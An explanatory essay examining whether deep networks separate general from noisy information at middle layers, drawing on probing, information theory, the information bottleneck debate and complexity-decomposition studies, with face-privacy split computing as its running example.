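# General and noisy information across the layers of a deep network, and the choice of middle layers for feature separation

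## The claim and the terms it uses

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a sequence of simpler steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. Training adjusts the constants in these computations until the final output is right on most of a large set of examples. Nobody specifies what the lists in between should contain, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out what information they hold.

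A recurring idea in research on deep networks is that some of the information in a network is general and dependable, some is detailed and noisy, and the balance between them changes from layer to layer. If engineers knew where the two kinds separate, they could split the network there, keep what the task needs and remove the rest, such as facts about a person that should stay private. They often choose a layer near the middle. Whether the evidence supports that choice depends a good deal on what "simple", "noisy" and "general" mean.

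### A face, a smile and a name

Suppose a network predicts whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Smiling is the label. The person's identity is the sensitive attribute, which the network does not need to reveal. The lighting is a nuisance, since it changes the pixels without changing the label. This example follows *Deep Private-Feature Extraction* (Osia, Taheri and colleagues, 2018), which uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with identity and 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the paper's set-up, a phone runs the early layers and sends the result to a company's server, which runs the remaining layers. The server should be able to infer attributes such as gender, age or smiling from that result, but not the person's identity. The split point is the last layer the phone runs.

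Here *x* stands for the pixel values of the photograph. The first layer computes *h*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), the next computes *h*₂ = *f*₂(*h*₁), and so on up to the last layer, *L*. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds some constants and then applies a nonlinear function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero (a ReLU). Without the nonlinear functions, the layers together would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. Running the layers in order is called the forward pass. *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, defines it as calculating and storing the intermediate variables from the input layer to the output layer. The list *h*ₗ that layer *l* produces for one photograph is that layer's feature. The layer's depth is *l*, or *l*/*L* as a fraction.

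The entries of a feature are not labelled, so researchers usually use a probe to find out what information they contain. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the network and fit a small linear classifier, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), to the feature *h* at one layer, training only *W* and *b*. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, probes trained to identify the object in a picture were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last. For the face network, one could train a smile probe and an identity probe at every layer and compare how their error rates change across the layers.

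A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read, but a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, give the example of an encrypted image, which contains exactly as much information as the original, though a simple decoder can extract almost none of it without the key. Similarly, an identity probe may fail at some layer because the information is there in a form the probe can't read.

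### The argument for a middle layer

Roughly, the argument is that a layer's feature is a sum of components, some simple to compute from the photograph and some complex. The simple components carry general content, such as the outline of a head, while the complex ones carry finer detail and more noise. Later layers come after more computation, so they hold more of the complex components and therefore more noise. Very early layers are still close to raw pixels, with smile, identity and lighting mixed together, and very late layers are noisy, so these features should be separated in the middle layers.

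The claim is a reconstruction from papers with quite different aims. The clearest source for the part about simple and complex components is *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (2020), in which Ren, Liu and colleagues split a feature into components and visualized them. From looking at the visualizations, they reported that simple components usually showed the "general shape" of objects, while complex ones corresponded to "detailed shape and noises". All the components came from the output of the last convolutional layer, so the observation doesn't compare layers. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image.)

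Other researchers assume, without arguing for it, that deeper layers recognize more complex features. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) leaves shallow layers out of its experiments on the grounds that they mostly recognize colour and texture, while deeper layers recognize objects and their parts.

Other papers choose middle layers by trial, without relying on a theory of noise. In *StyleID* (2022), a method for anonymizing faces by changing a few layers of an image generator, layers 5 to 9 typically separated identity best. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) concerns edits to a generated face, such as making it older while keeping it recognizable. In its tests, layer 10 of one text encoder together with layer 28 of another worked best. The paper describes these layers as mid-level,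 but the encoders have 12 and 32 layers, so both are more than four fifths of the way through. The term "middle" evidently covers layers quite far from the centre.

A rival argument, which Osia and colleagues describe and reject, favors the later layers. It holds that higher layers give a more abstract representation and drop irrelevant information, including sensitive information, so simply cutting the network late enough should protect the user. Osia and colleagues reply that earlier work had reconstructed recognizable faces from intermediate layers of a gender classifier, so there is no guarantee that identity information is gone. Yet when they added training to remove that information, the later of the four layers they tried generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy. The two arguments disagree about whether noise increases or decreases with depth, but they could both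 be right because they largely use "noise" in different senses.

### Complexity order, interaction order and depth

Behind the step from "complex" to "deep" there are three scales, and each can change while the others stay put.

Ren and colleagues assign a complexity order to each component of a feature. A component has order *l* if a network with *l* nonlinear layers can compute it from the input but a network with *l* − 1 cannot. Computing the average brightness of the photograph requires no nonlinear layers. Detecting whether the corners of the mouth turn up, at any head angle and in any light, presumably requires several.

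*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measures what a set of input variables, such as patches of the photograph, contributes jointly, beyond what its smaller subsets contribute. The paper defines the order of an interaction as the number of variables in the set. The two corners of the mouth, for example, form an interaction of order 2. Their joint effect is the network's score with both visible, minus the score with only the left visible, minus the score with only the right visible, plus the score with neither visible.

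Interaction order and the number of layers needed to compute a function are different quantities, although both papers use the term "complexity". Suppose each of 100 patches is either present (1) or absent (0). Adding them up, subtracting 99 and replacing negative results with zero gives 1 when every patch is present and 0 otherwise. This is an interaction of order 100, but a single nonlinear layer can compute it. Conversely, a function of one patch's brightness that rises and falls many times has an interaction order of 1, but a network with narrow layers needs many layers to represent it.

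Finally, depth is a property of the layer. It sets an upper limit on the complexity order of the layer's components, but no lower limit. A layer with ten nonlinear steps before it cannot hold a component that needs eleven, so early layers have to be simple. A late layer can also be simple, because a deep network can compute a simple function. Ren and colleagues give the example of a deep network fitted to a linear regression problem, where the architecture allows very complex features but the task requires none.

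Late layers in trained networks contain simple features. Fel and colleagues extracted 10,000 directions from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 and scored each by how early in the network a linear probe could recover it. The simplest included detectors for sky, sea, lines and blurred backgrounds. ResNets have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, *f*ₗ₊₁ = *f*ₗ + *g*ₗ(*f*ₗ), and the simple features pass through these connections nearly unchanged. The most complex included detectors for ears, whiskers and insect legs. These complex features are not noise, although the network relied on them less than on the simple ones.

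*Not All Features Are Equal* (2019) deliberately builds the same fact into its toy problem, where one input variable can go straight to the final linear stage while two others have to pass through a hidden layer first. *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs* (2022) discusses a large network, VGG-16, that classifies handwritten digits. The digits are so simple that the network's high layers have spare capacity, and some of the channels in those layers may end up nearly identical.

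The expected order can reverse. The experiments in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) combined a handwritten digit, the simple feature, with a small photograph of an object, the complex one. After ordinary training of a ResNet-50, a probe could partly decode the complex feature from the earlier layers. The later layers mostly represented the digit instead, so someone who cut the network there would not have found the complex content they expected.

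### What "noise" refers to

The word covers at least five things in this literature, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence about the next.

The simplest meaning of "noise" is random perturbation of the input, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Cheng and colleagues added small random values to each input and measured how much the effect of each interaction varied. The effects of interactions among few variables varied less than those of interactions among many. The researchers also use "noisy patterns" for interactions with almost no effect on the output, a meaning unrelated to perturbing the input.

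A label can be wrong even when the photograph is clean, as when someone marks a frowning face as smiling. A large network can fit such an example by memorizing it. Alain and Bengio point out that very large models can fit entirely random labels, and that their own probes could do the same if they had too many inputs, which would make the probes' results meaningless.

"Noise" can also refer to content that doesn't matter for the task. Ren and colleagues say that activations irrelevant to the task can usually count as noise, which would include the lighting and the wallpaper behind the head even in a flawless photograph. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, start from the same idea. They write the input as a mixture of task features and nuisance factors and train one encoder for each. An encoder trained only to capture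 noise could meet that requirement by outputting random numbers, so they also train the noise encoder to help predict the label. As a result, the part they call "noise" contains both accidental correlations and faint but useful signal, and further layers of their method process it again to recover the signal.

Noise can also mean whatever differs between networks trained for the same task. In *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) reconstruct one network's feature from another's and regard the part that can't be reconstructed as mainly unreliable knowledge or noise. However, their comparison of a weak classifier of bird species (56.97% accuracy) with a strong one (73.09%) shows that this leftover part can also contain useful knowledge. The leftover in the weak network looked like noisy activations, but the leftover in the strong network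 included patterns on the bird's torso that the weak one had missed, which they call blind spots of the weak network. The method can also classify irrelevant information as reliable. For example, if every retrained smile detector responds to lighting, the method would treat information about lighting as reliable because it is consistent across the networks.

The last term is adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that someone computes to flip the network's output. It is often too small to see. Because the change is designed rather than random, a component that is stable under camera grain may still be easily disrupted by it.

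Identity is none of these. It is a stable fact about the person in the photograph, whatever the lighting, and a network can pick it up without any accident of a particular training run. The nearest fit is task-irrelevant content, but the fit is poor. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell gender from faces, then tried to identify people from its last-layer features. They succeeded 33.65% of the time across 500 people, compared with 1.42% for guessing. They describe the gender label and identity as almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient (Cramér's V) of 0.044. This is hard to accept, because if each person in the data has one gender label, identity determines the label completely and the standard formula gives 1.

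Smiling is less closely tied to identity, though some celebrities no doubt smile in nearly every picture. Osia and colleagues found that hiding identity became harder as they trained the network to preserve more facial attributes, because the attributes are correlated with identity. A method that removes noise need not remove information about identity, and a method that removes identity may also remove some information about smiling.

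Nuisances and personal traits can also change differently across the layers. *AttriBE* (2026) examines networks that recognize people by their bodies. Head or body angle, a nuisance for that task, was most readable in the intermediate layers, while body mass index became more prominent in the deeper ones. Separating features at the middle of those networks would therefore mean doing it where the nuisance is most readable.

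### Three senses of "general"

"General" also has several meanings. Liang and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, treat content as dependable or generalizable when separately trained networks share it. In research on transfer, where engineers reuse part of one network for a new task, a layer is general if it works well on other tasks. Alain and Bengio summarize the usual finding, from 2014 work by Yosinski and others, that the first layers of an image network would work well on a different dataset, the last layers are specific to their own, and the change is spread over several layers. Ren and colleagues use "general shape" to mean coarse rather than detailed shape.

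Even in ordinary examples, a feature can be general in one of these senses and not in another. An edge filter in the first layer is useful for almost any visual task but responds to fine local detail, so it is general for transfer but not coarse. Fel and colleagues found watermark detectors among the simple features. Two networks trained on the same pictures could easily share such a detector, but it would be useless for recognizing a smile. Identity features are detailed, yet they would be useful for many other tasks, including some that the person in the photograph would object to. The argument for a middle layer starts with information that is general in the sense of coarse, observed at a single late layer, but its choice of split point requires "general" to mean useful or safe to keep.

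## What information theory says about noise and depth

The argument for a middle layer assumes that noise builds up as a photograph passes through the network. Under information theory's definition of the information a layer holds, which doesn't involve a probe, this assumption is false for noise that arrives with the photograph, because a later layer can't hold more of that noise than an earlier one.

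### Information can only be lost

The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a feature *h* and a label *Y* it is

*I*(*h*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *h*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*h*, *y*) / (*p*(*h*) *p*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of feature and label. *H*(*Y*), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the feature, and *H*(*Y* | *h*) is what remains afterwards. If half the photographs show a smile, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. A feature that settles whether the person is smiling has a mutual information of 1 bit with the label, and an unrelated feature has 0. Recoding the feature reversibly doesn't change the number, which is one reason why Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used it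 to compare layers.

They also rely on the data processing inequality. When each layer takes its input only from the layer before,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*h*₁; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*h*₂; *Y*) ≥ … ≥ *I*(*h*_L; *Y*).

The same chain holds if we replace *Y* with a sensitive attribute *S*, a nuisance *N* or the photograph *X*. Layer 6 receives information about the photograph only through layer 5, so it can't contain anything about the person that layer 5 has lost.

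The inequality fails if a side input, such as the user's name, joins the network partway through. In a network with residual connections, the sum *f*ₗ + *g*ₗ(*f*ₗ) depends only on *f*ₗ, so the chain holds from one sum to the next. Activations inside *g*ₗ are only part of what the network carries forward, and the next sum can contain information they lack because *f*ₗ also bypasses *g*ₗ. The inequality applies to true values, and estimates can violate it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, mention an earlier study of VGG-16 in which the estimates respected the inequality at all but one layer. VGG-16 has neither side inputs nor residual connections, so that exception must be an estimation error.

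Measured in bits, the last layer contains the least information about the sensitive attribute, and the first layer contains the most about the label. If a late layer still determines whether the person is smiling, no earlier layer contains more information about that label or less about the sensitive attribute. Splitting the network at a middle layer therefore needs another justification, such as a phone too slow to run the later layers or a wish to keep information for other tasks.

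The inequality doesn't cover randomness that the network itself generates. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and this kind of noise can accumulate from layer to layer.

### Present but unreadable

A small example shows that information can be present but hard to read. Let *a* and *b* be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. Then *a* XOR *b* is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they agree.

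| Layer | Feature | Information about *b* | Can a linear probe read *b*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*a*, *a* XOR *b*) | 1 bit | No |
| 2 | (*a*, *b*) | 1 bit | Yes |
| 3 | *a* | 0 bits | No |

Layer 1 holds two numbers, *a* and *c* = *a* XOR *b*. Their XOR gives *b*, but neither number alone carries any information about *b*. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use XOR to illustrate this property, which they call synergy. A linear probe can't recover *b* because it weights the two numbers separately and adds the results. After ordinary training it assigns a probability of one half to each answer, and even the best linear boundary gets one of the four cases wrong. The network needs just one ReLU unit to compute *b* in the step to layer 2: *b* = *a* + *c* − 2 max(0, *a* + *c* − 1).

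If *b* is the sensitive attribute, layers 1 and 2 both leak it completely, but an engineer who checks each layer with a linear probe will conclude that only layer 2 does. The probe's accuracy rises and then falls with depth, while the information about *b* stays constant and then falls. This difference also explains how Alain and Bengio's object probes could improve with depth even though later layers have no more information about the object than earlier ones. The disagreement over whether noise increases or decreases with depth can arise in the same way.

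Spiridonov and colleagues measured a quantity between these two extremes in nine image networks. For each convolutional layer, they measured how much of the variance in the small input patches its filters read could be reconstructed from the layer's output by a linear decoder. They relate this to V-information, which includes only the information that a restricted family of decoders can extract. In seven of the nine networks, the fraction of variance reconstructed fell from about 1.0 at the first layer with filters wider than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer.

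How much a layer compresses its input predicted recoverability better than depth did. In ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, where different types of layer alternate, the correlation between depth and recoverability was weak and not statistically significant. The measure of compression is the number of directions that hold 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. Four ResNet-50 layers of identical shape had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the layer at 0.85 had a compression ratio about half that of the others. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones changed recoverability by at most about 0.1, averaged over a network's layers, so a good part of the information loss comes from the architecture, whatever the label is.

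These figures can't identify a split point. They compare each layer with its own input, so the rise from 0.49 to 0.79 at the end of EfficientNet-B0 doesn't mean that information lost earlier has come back. Variance also doesn't distinguish useful information, such as the smile, from noise, such as the wallpaper.

### A minimum that no layer escapes

Suppose the feature at the split point determines the label. The label is then one more step of processing after the feature, and the data processing inequality gives

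*I*(*h*ₗ; *S*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *S*).

The right-hand side does not depend on depth. If half the photographs show smiles, half show women, and the two properties agree in 80% of cases, then *I*(*Y*; *S*) = 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.28 bits. A server that receives only the answer "smiling" or "not smiling" can guess the person's gender correctly 80% of the time. No choice of layer or separation method can reduce the information about gender below this bound without making the smile detector worse. For a network that makes mistakes, the same bound holds with its prediction in place of the true label.

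Networks often leak far more than the minimum their task requires. Knowing someone's gender can at most double the success rate of a blind guess at who they are, but Song and Shmatikov did about 24 times better than guessing by using the last-layer features of their gender classifier. Almost all of that leakage was unnecessary for the task, even though it came from the last layer.

### The information bottleneck dispute

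A network trained only to predict smiles has no explicit reason to discard identity. The information bottleneck theory proposed that training makes it discard irrelevant content anyway. Naftali Tishby and two colleagues had introduced the bottleneck in 1999 as a general method of summarizing data. It looks for the feature that minimizes

*I*(*X*; *h*) − *β* *I*(*h*; *Y*).

The first term penalizes everything the feature retains about the photograph, and the second rewards what it retains about the label. The constant *β* sets how many bits about the photograph are worth keeping for one bit about the label.

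Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested whether ordinary training approaches this optimum. Their networks classified all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes, by a rule that depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to. An ideal feature would therefore need at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information. To estimate the information in each layer, they divided the range of every neuron's output into 30 equal bins. Information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the data. Information about the input then fell over a much longer phase, fastest in the layers nearest the output. They attributed this compression to randomness in training and suggested that it explains why deep networks generalize to new data. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, information about the label also fell during the compression phase.

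Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original networks' tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. When they replaced it with ReLU, which levels off on one side only, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. The reason can be seen in a single neuron. As training increases its weight, tanh pushes nearly every output close to −1 or 1, so the outputs fall into the two end bins and the estimated information drops to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half the outputs are zero and the other half keep spreading over more bins. Saxe and colleagues also found the same compression when they removed the randomness from training. Some of their networks compressed but generalized poorly, some generalized well without compressing, and some did neither.

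*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that *I*(*X*; *h*) can't change during training in a deterministic network with a strictly increasing nonlinearity such as tanh. If the inputs vary continuously, *I*(*X*; *h*) is infinite. If there are finitely many inputs, it equals *H*(*X*) for almost any setting of the weights, because two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. The 4,096 patterns remain distinguishable, even if their activations differ only in the tenth decimal place. The fluctuations in the earlier plots therefore came from the binning.

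Goldfeld and colleagues then trained networks with a little random noise added to each hidden neuron, during both training and use, so that tiny differences were actually lost. Some of these networks compressed because features of examples from the same class clustered so tightly that the noise blurred them together. The binned estimates from earlier work had measured the same clustering. But constraining the weights prevented tight clusters and eliminated the compression, and the constrained network was slightly more accurate on test data (98% against 97%).

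In a network that reads handwritten digits, 10,000 images produced almost 10,000 different codes in the hidden layers, even when only the sign of each activation was kept. This matters for privacy because such a code works as a fingerprint of its image. Someone with a code and a set of candidate images could run each image through the network and see which one matches, even if the classes had clustered well.

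More recent work has mostly changed the quantity being measured. Westphal and colleagues replace *I*(*X*; *h*) with a measure of synergy among the inputs and find compression with ReLU and several other nonlinearities. Their measure gives one curve for the whole network rather than one per layer, so it can't help with choosing where to split. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still describes training as memorization followed by compression. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies these ideas to language models but acknowledges the doubts about how general the original findings were.

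The most useful result in this dispute for feature separation is probably a smaller experiment by Saxe and colleagues. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that didn't. Total information about the input showed no compression phase, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell while the network was still learning from the other 30. So training can suppress irrelevant inputs without overall compression. They had to assume some noise in the hidden layer to get finite numbers, so the result shows that the irrelevant inputs became faint, not that they vanished.

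### Minimal features and invariance

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, connect the bottleneck to nuisances more directly. A feature is sufficient if it keeps all the information the photograph has about the label, *I*(*h*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*). It is minimal if no other sufficient feature keeps less about the photograph. For a sufficient feature and a nuisance *N* that is independent of the label,

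*I*(*h*; *N*) ≤ *I*(*h*; *X*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Everything the feature holds about the label and the nuisance comes from the photograph. Because the label and the nuisance are independent, the two amounts of information can't overlap, so their sum is at most *I*(*h*; *X*). Subtracting the information the label requires gives the most the feature can hold about the nuisance. Reducing *I*(*h*; *X*) while keeping the feature sufficient therefore removes information about lighting, camera grain and every other nuisance, without anyone having to list them.

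*A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) concludes that if a layer loses information about the input but remains sufficient, it is closer to minimal than the layer before, and so less sensitive to nuisances. This favors splitting at the last layer that is still sufficient, wherever that is.

The argument requires the nuisance to be independent of the label, and gender in the 80% example isn't. Also, *I*(*h*; *X*) is infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, so the inequality is true but useless unless the network adds noise or rounds its activations. Methods that add noise and train for a small *I*(*h*; *X*) avoid this second problem, but Ning and colleagues object that compressing all information uniformly removes faint useful signals along with the noise.

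### How classes separate from layer to layer

Since mutual information is so hard to use in ordinary networks, some researchers measure the clustering itself. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, define the "separation fuzziness" of a layer as

*D* = Tr(*SS*_w *SS*_b⁺),

where *SS*_w describes how features vary within each class, *SS*_b describes how the class averages differ, ⁺ is a generalized inverse and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For two classes, this amounts to projecting all the features onto the line through the two class averages and dividing the spread within the classes by the spread between them.

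He and Su found that each layer of a trained network multiplies the fuzziness *D* by roughly the same factor, *D*ₗ ≈ *ρ*ˡ*D*₀. In a 20-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, *ρ* was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. By that formula, about 13% of the initial fuzziness remains after layer 10 and 2% after layer 19. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no special change at the middle layers.

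The regularity appears only late in training; before that, the early layers do more of the separating. In residual networks it holds for blocks rather than single layers. It fails without batch normalization (a step that rescales each layer's activations) and doesn't seem to hold for the language model BERT. *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2018) found that class separation improved steadily with depth on handwritten digits, but that early layers could make the classes less separate on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) derives a similar geometric rate for networks without nonlinear functions.

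*D* reflects variation within a class only along directions in which the class averages differ. For a smile detector, identity and lighting are both variation within a class, but the law does not imply that they fade at a constant rate. If a feature stored the smile in one coordinate and the person's identity in all the others, *D* could fall almost to zero while the identity remained perfectly readable.

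Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, use a ratio that counts variation in every direction and try to explain why many networks don't follow He and Su's law. They compare a network to a row of blocks joined by springs, with one end fixed to a wall and a steady pull on the other. Each spring is a layer, with the input at the wall, and its stretch represents how much that layer separates the classes. Without friction, all the springs stretch equally, as in the law. Friction represents the network's nonlinearity. It absorbs some of the pull at each block, so the springs near the wall stretch less and the deep layers do most of the separation.

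Random shaking, which stands for noise in training, loosens the blocks. If the springs have stiffness *k* and the friction is *μ*→ toward the pull and *μ*← away from it, then without shaking each spring stretches *μ*→/*k* more than its neighbor on the wall side. With strong shaking, the difference becomes (*μ*→ − *μ*←)/2*k*. If *μ*← is larger, the difference is negative and the shallow layers do most of the separating. Shi and colleagues argue that this case applies to networks because noise such as dropout accumulates as it passes forward through the layers, so the training signal is least reliable in the deepest ones.

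Their experiments with handwritten digits matched this pattern. More dropout, smaller batches, a higher learning rate or noisier data all moved class separation toward the shallow layers, and test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed about equally to the separation. Two networks with the same architecture could therefore have different best split points just because they were trained with different batch sizes. The theory describes where a network learns to separate classes when training is noisy, not where it stores the noise. In the noisy-data experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly reset some labels and added random values to the pixels at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from wrong labels alone.

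## Splitting one layer's features by complexity

The idea that simple components carry general content and complex ones carry noise comes mainly from pictures of one layer's components in a paper that Ren and colleagues posted in 2020 and published at a machine learning conference in 2021. They also measured how useful each component is, how much it over-fits the training examples and whether other networks learn it, but these measurements support the idea less well than the pictures do.

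### Imitating a feature with deeper and deeper networks

Ren and colleagues write the feature that a layer produces for a photograph *x* as

*f*(*x*) = *c*₁(*x*) + *c*₂(*x*) + … + *c*_M(*x*) + Δ*f*(*x*),

where *c*ₗ is the component of complexity order *l*, *M* is the highest order they examine, and Δ*f* is whatever needs more nonlinear layers than that. Finding these components exactly would mean searching through every possible network with *l* nonlinear layers, so they approximate them. They train a new network, a "disentangler" Φₗ with *l* nonlinear layers, to output the feature when it receives the same photograph. Training minimizes the squared error ‖*f*(*x*) − Φₗ(*x*)‖². The technique comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

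A disentangler with *l* nonlinear layers should capture everything of order *l* or lower. Subtracting the next shallower one leaves the component of order *l*:

*c*ₗ(*x*) = Φₗ(*x*) − Φₗ₋₁(*x*).

For example, one entry of the feature might have the value 5.0 for a photograph. If disentanglers with 4, 7 and 13 nonlinear layers output 3.8, 4.5 and 4.9 for that entry, its components are 3.8, 0.7 and 0.4, with a remainder of 0.1.

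Training a disentangler for every order would take too much computation, so Ren and colleagues trained six, with 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 nonlinear layers. Each component therefore covers a range of orders. For example, the component labelled 13 is Φ₁₃ − Φ₇, which covers orders 8 to 13. They applied the method to VGG-16 and to seven ResNets with 8 to 44 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, on bird species (CUB200-2011) or on dog breeds (Stanford Dogs). They cropped the bird and dog images to the animal, which removed much of the background. In the main experiments, they decomposed the output of the last convolutional layer or the last residual block.

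The definition needs a limit on width because a single nonlinear layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. With unlimited width, almost every component would have an order close to 1. Ren and colleagues added a fixed width to the definition in the conference version, according to a Chinese reader's notes. In the preprint, they varied the width of the disentanglers by a factor of 32 and found similar distributions of components, so the choice of width seems to matter little in practice.

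### Size, usefulness and over-fitting

The simplest of their metrics is the significance of a component, its variance across photographs as a fraction of the variance of the whole feature:

*ρ*ₗ = Var[*c*ₗ(*x*)] / Var[*f*(*x*)].

These fractions need not add up to 1, because components can be correlated. A component can also vary a lot without helping the network classify anything.

To measure usefulness, Ren and colleagues ask how much each component reduces the training loss, a number that says how wrong the network's predictions are on the training examples. The answer depends on which other components are present. They therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which one could add the components:

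*φ*ₗ = Σ *p*(*S*) [*v*(*S* ∪ {*c*ₗ}) − *v*(*S*)], with *p*(*S*) = |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!.

Here *S* runs over the sets of components that leave out *c*ₗ, *M* is now the number of components, and *v*(*S*) is the negative of the training loss when the network uses only the components in *S* together with Δ*f*.

Suppose there are two components, one simple and one complex. The loss is 2.0 with neither, 0.8 with only the simple one, 1.6 with only the complex one and 0.6 with both. The simple component reduces the loss by 1.2 if it is added first and by 1.0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.1. The complex one reduces the loss by 0.4 if added first and by 0.2 if added second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to the whole reduction of 1.4. Dividing *φ*ₗ by the component's standard deviation gives its effectiveness, or usefulness relative to its size.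 The network's remaining layers were not trained on incomplete features, so the values partly reflect how those layers respond to unfamiliar input.

Ren and colleagues measure over-fitting with the same rule but a different payoff, the gap between the loss on test and training photographs. They divide a component's contribution to this gap by its contribution to reducing the training loss. If the complex component above added 0.15 to the gap, its over-fitting score would be 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. If it had reduced the training loss by only 0.01, the score would be 15. The score is therefore unstable for components that barely reduce the training loss.

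### Reliability across retrained networks

The reliability metric builds on a method by Liang and colleagues, from the same group, that uses a small network with up to *K* nonlinear layers to reconstruct one network's feature from another's. This splits the reconstructed feature into parts that need 0, 1, 2, up to *K* nonlinear steps, plus a remainder that the small network can't reconstruct. The part that needs no nonlinear step counts as the most strictly consistent. For example, if one network held the same numbers as the other in shuffled order, a linear step could restore the order, and the two would be fully consistent.

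Liang and colleagues also use the term "order", but they count the nonlinear steps needed to translate one network's feature into another's. A component might take thirty nonlinear layers to compute from the photograph but none to translate between two networks that have both learned it. A high complexity order therefore doesn't make a component unreliable by definition, and experiments are needed to tell whether complex components tend to be unreliable.

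The approach assumes that well-trained networks ideally converge on similar knowledge. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that networks with different starting weights usually end up with different representations, even when they learn from the same data. The shared knowledge is therefore a conservative subset of what each network has learned, and the rest can include useful content, as their bird classifiers showed.

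Ren and colleagues extended this to three networks at once. A single disentangler feeds three linear output layers, each approximating one network's feature. Further linear layers are trained to recover the disentangler's output from each approximation, which pushes the approximations towards content that all three networks share. The reliability of Φₗ is the variance of this shared part divided by the variance of Φₗ. This score is cumulative up to order *l*, so it doesn't isolate the complex components. The charts stop at order 25.

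The two reference networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments were always ResNet-44s trained on the full dataset. A network trained on 200 images can therefore score low on reliability simply because it hasn't learned what those two have. Reliability rose with the number of training images, which Ren and colleagues read as a sign that more data helps a network learn more reliable features.

### What the experiments found

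Ren and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, but they tested the decomposition on tasks of known difficulty. They built networks with random weights and 0, 2, 8, 26 or 80 nonlinear layers, then trained a target network with 19 nonlinear layers to reproduce each one's output. Targets that learned harder tasks contained more high-order components. For the hardest task, according to the reader's notes, the components labelled 7 and 13 grew most. This is good evidence that the method detects real differences in complexity, at least when comparing networks.

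The effectiveness results fit the popular claim only for shallow networks. In ResNet-8 and ResNet-14, simple components were much more effective than complex ones. In deeper networks, components of medium complexity tended to be the most effective, so keeping only the simplest part of a deep network's feature would discard some of its most effective components.

Over-fitting, the metric closest to memorization, showed no clear pattern at high complexity. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because the complex components contributed so little, which is plausible given how the ratio works. Simple components could over-fit too, usually more so in networks trained on fewer images.

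Ren and colleagues then took trained ResNets and replaced the feature with its low-complexity part, Φ₇, before passing it to the rest of the network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images rose, with plotted gains between 0 and 5 percentage points for training sets of 200 to 50,000 images. This is the experiment most like feature separation, since it keeps one part of a feature and discards the other. They did this at the end of the network, so the result doesn't support separating features in the middle.

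The gains may not come from removing complex components. ResNet-8, one of the networks in the test, has only seven nonlinear steps before the output of its last block, so by definition its feature had no components above order 7 to remove. Perhaps the imitation itself helped, because a disentangler that can't copy a feature perfectly will tend to miss its irregularities first. But the paper's appendix reports a 3.48% decrease in test accuracy for a network of the same seven-layer design that had learned to imitate a ResNet-32 trained on 1,000 images. Ren and colleagues give this as an example of reduced over-fitting, so "decrease" may be a slip.

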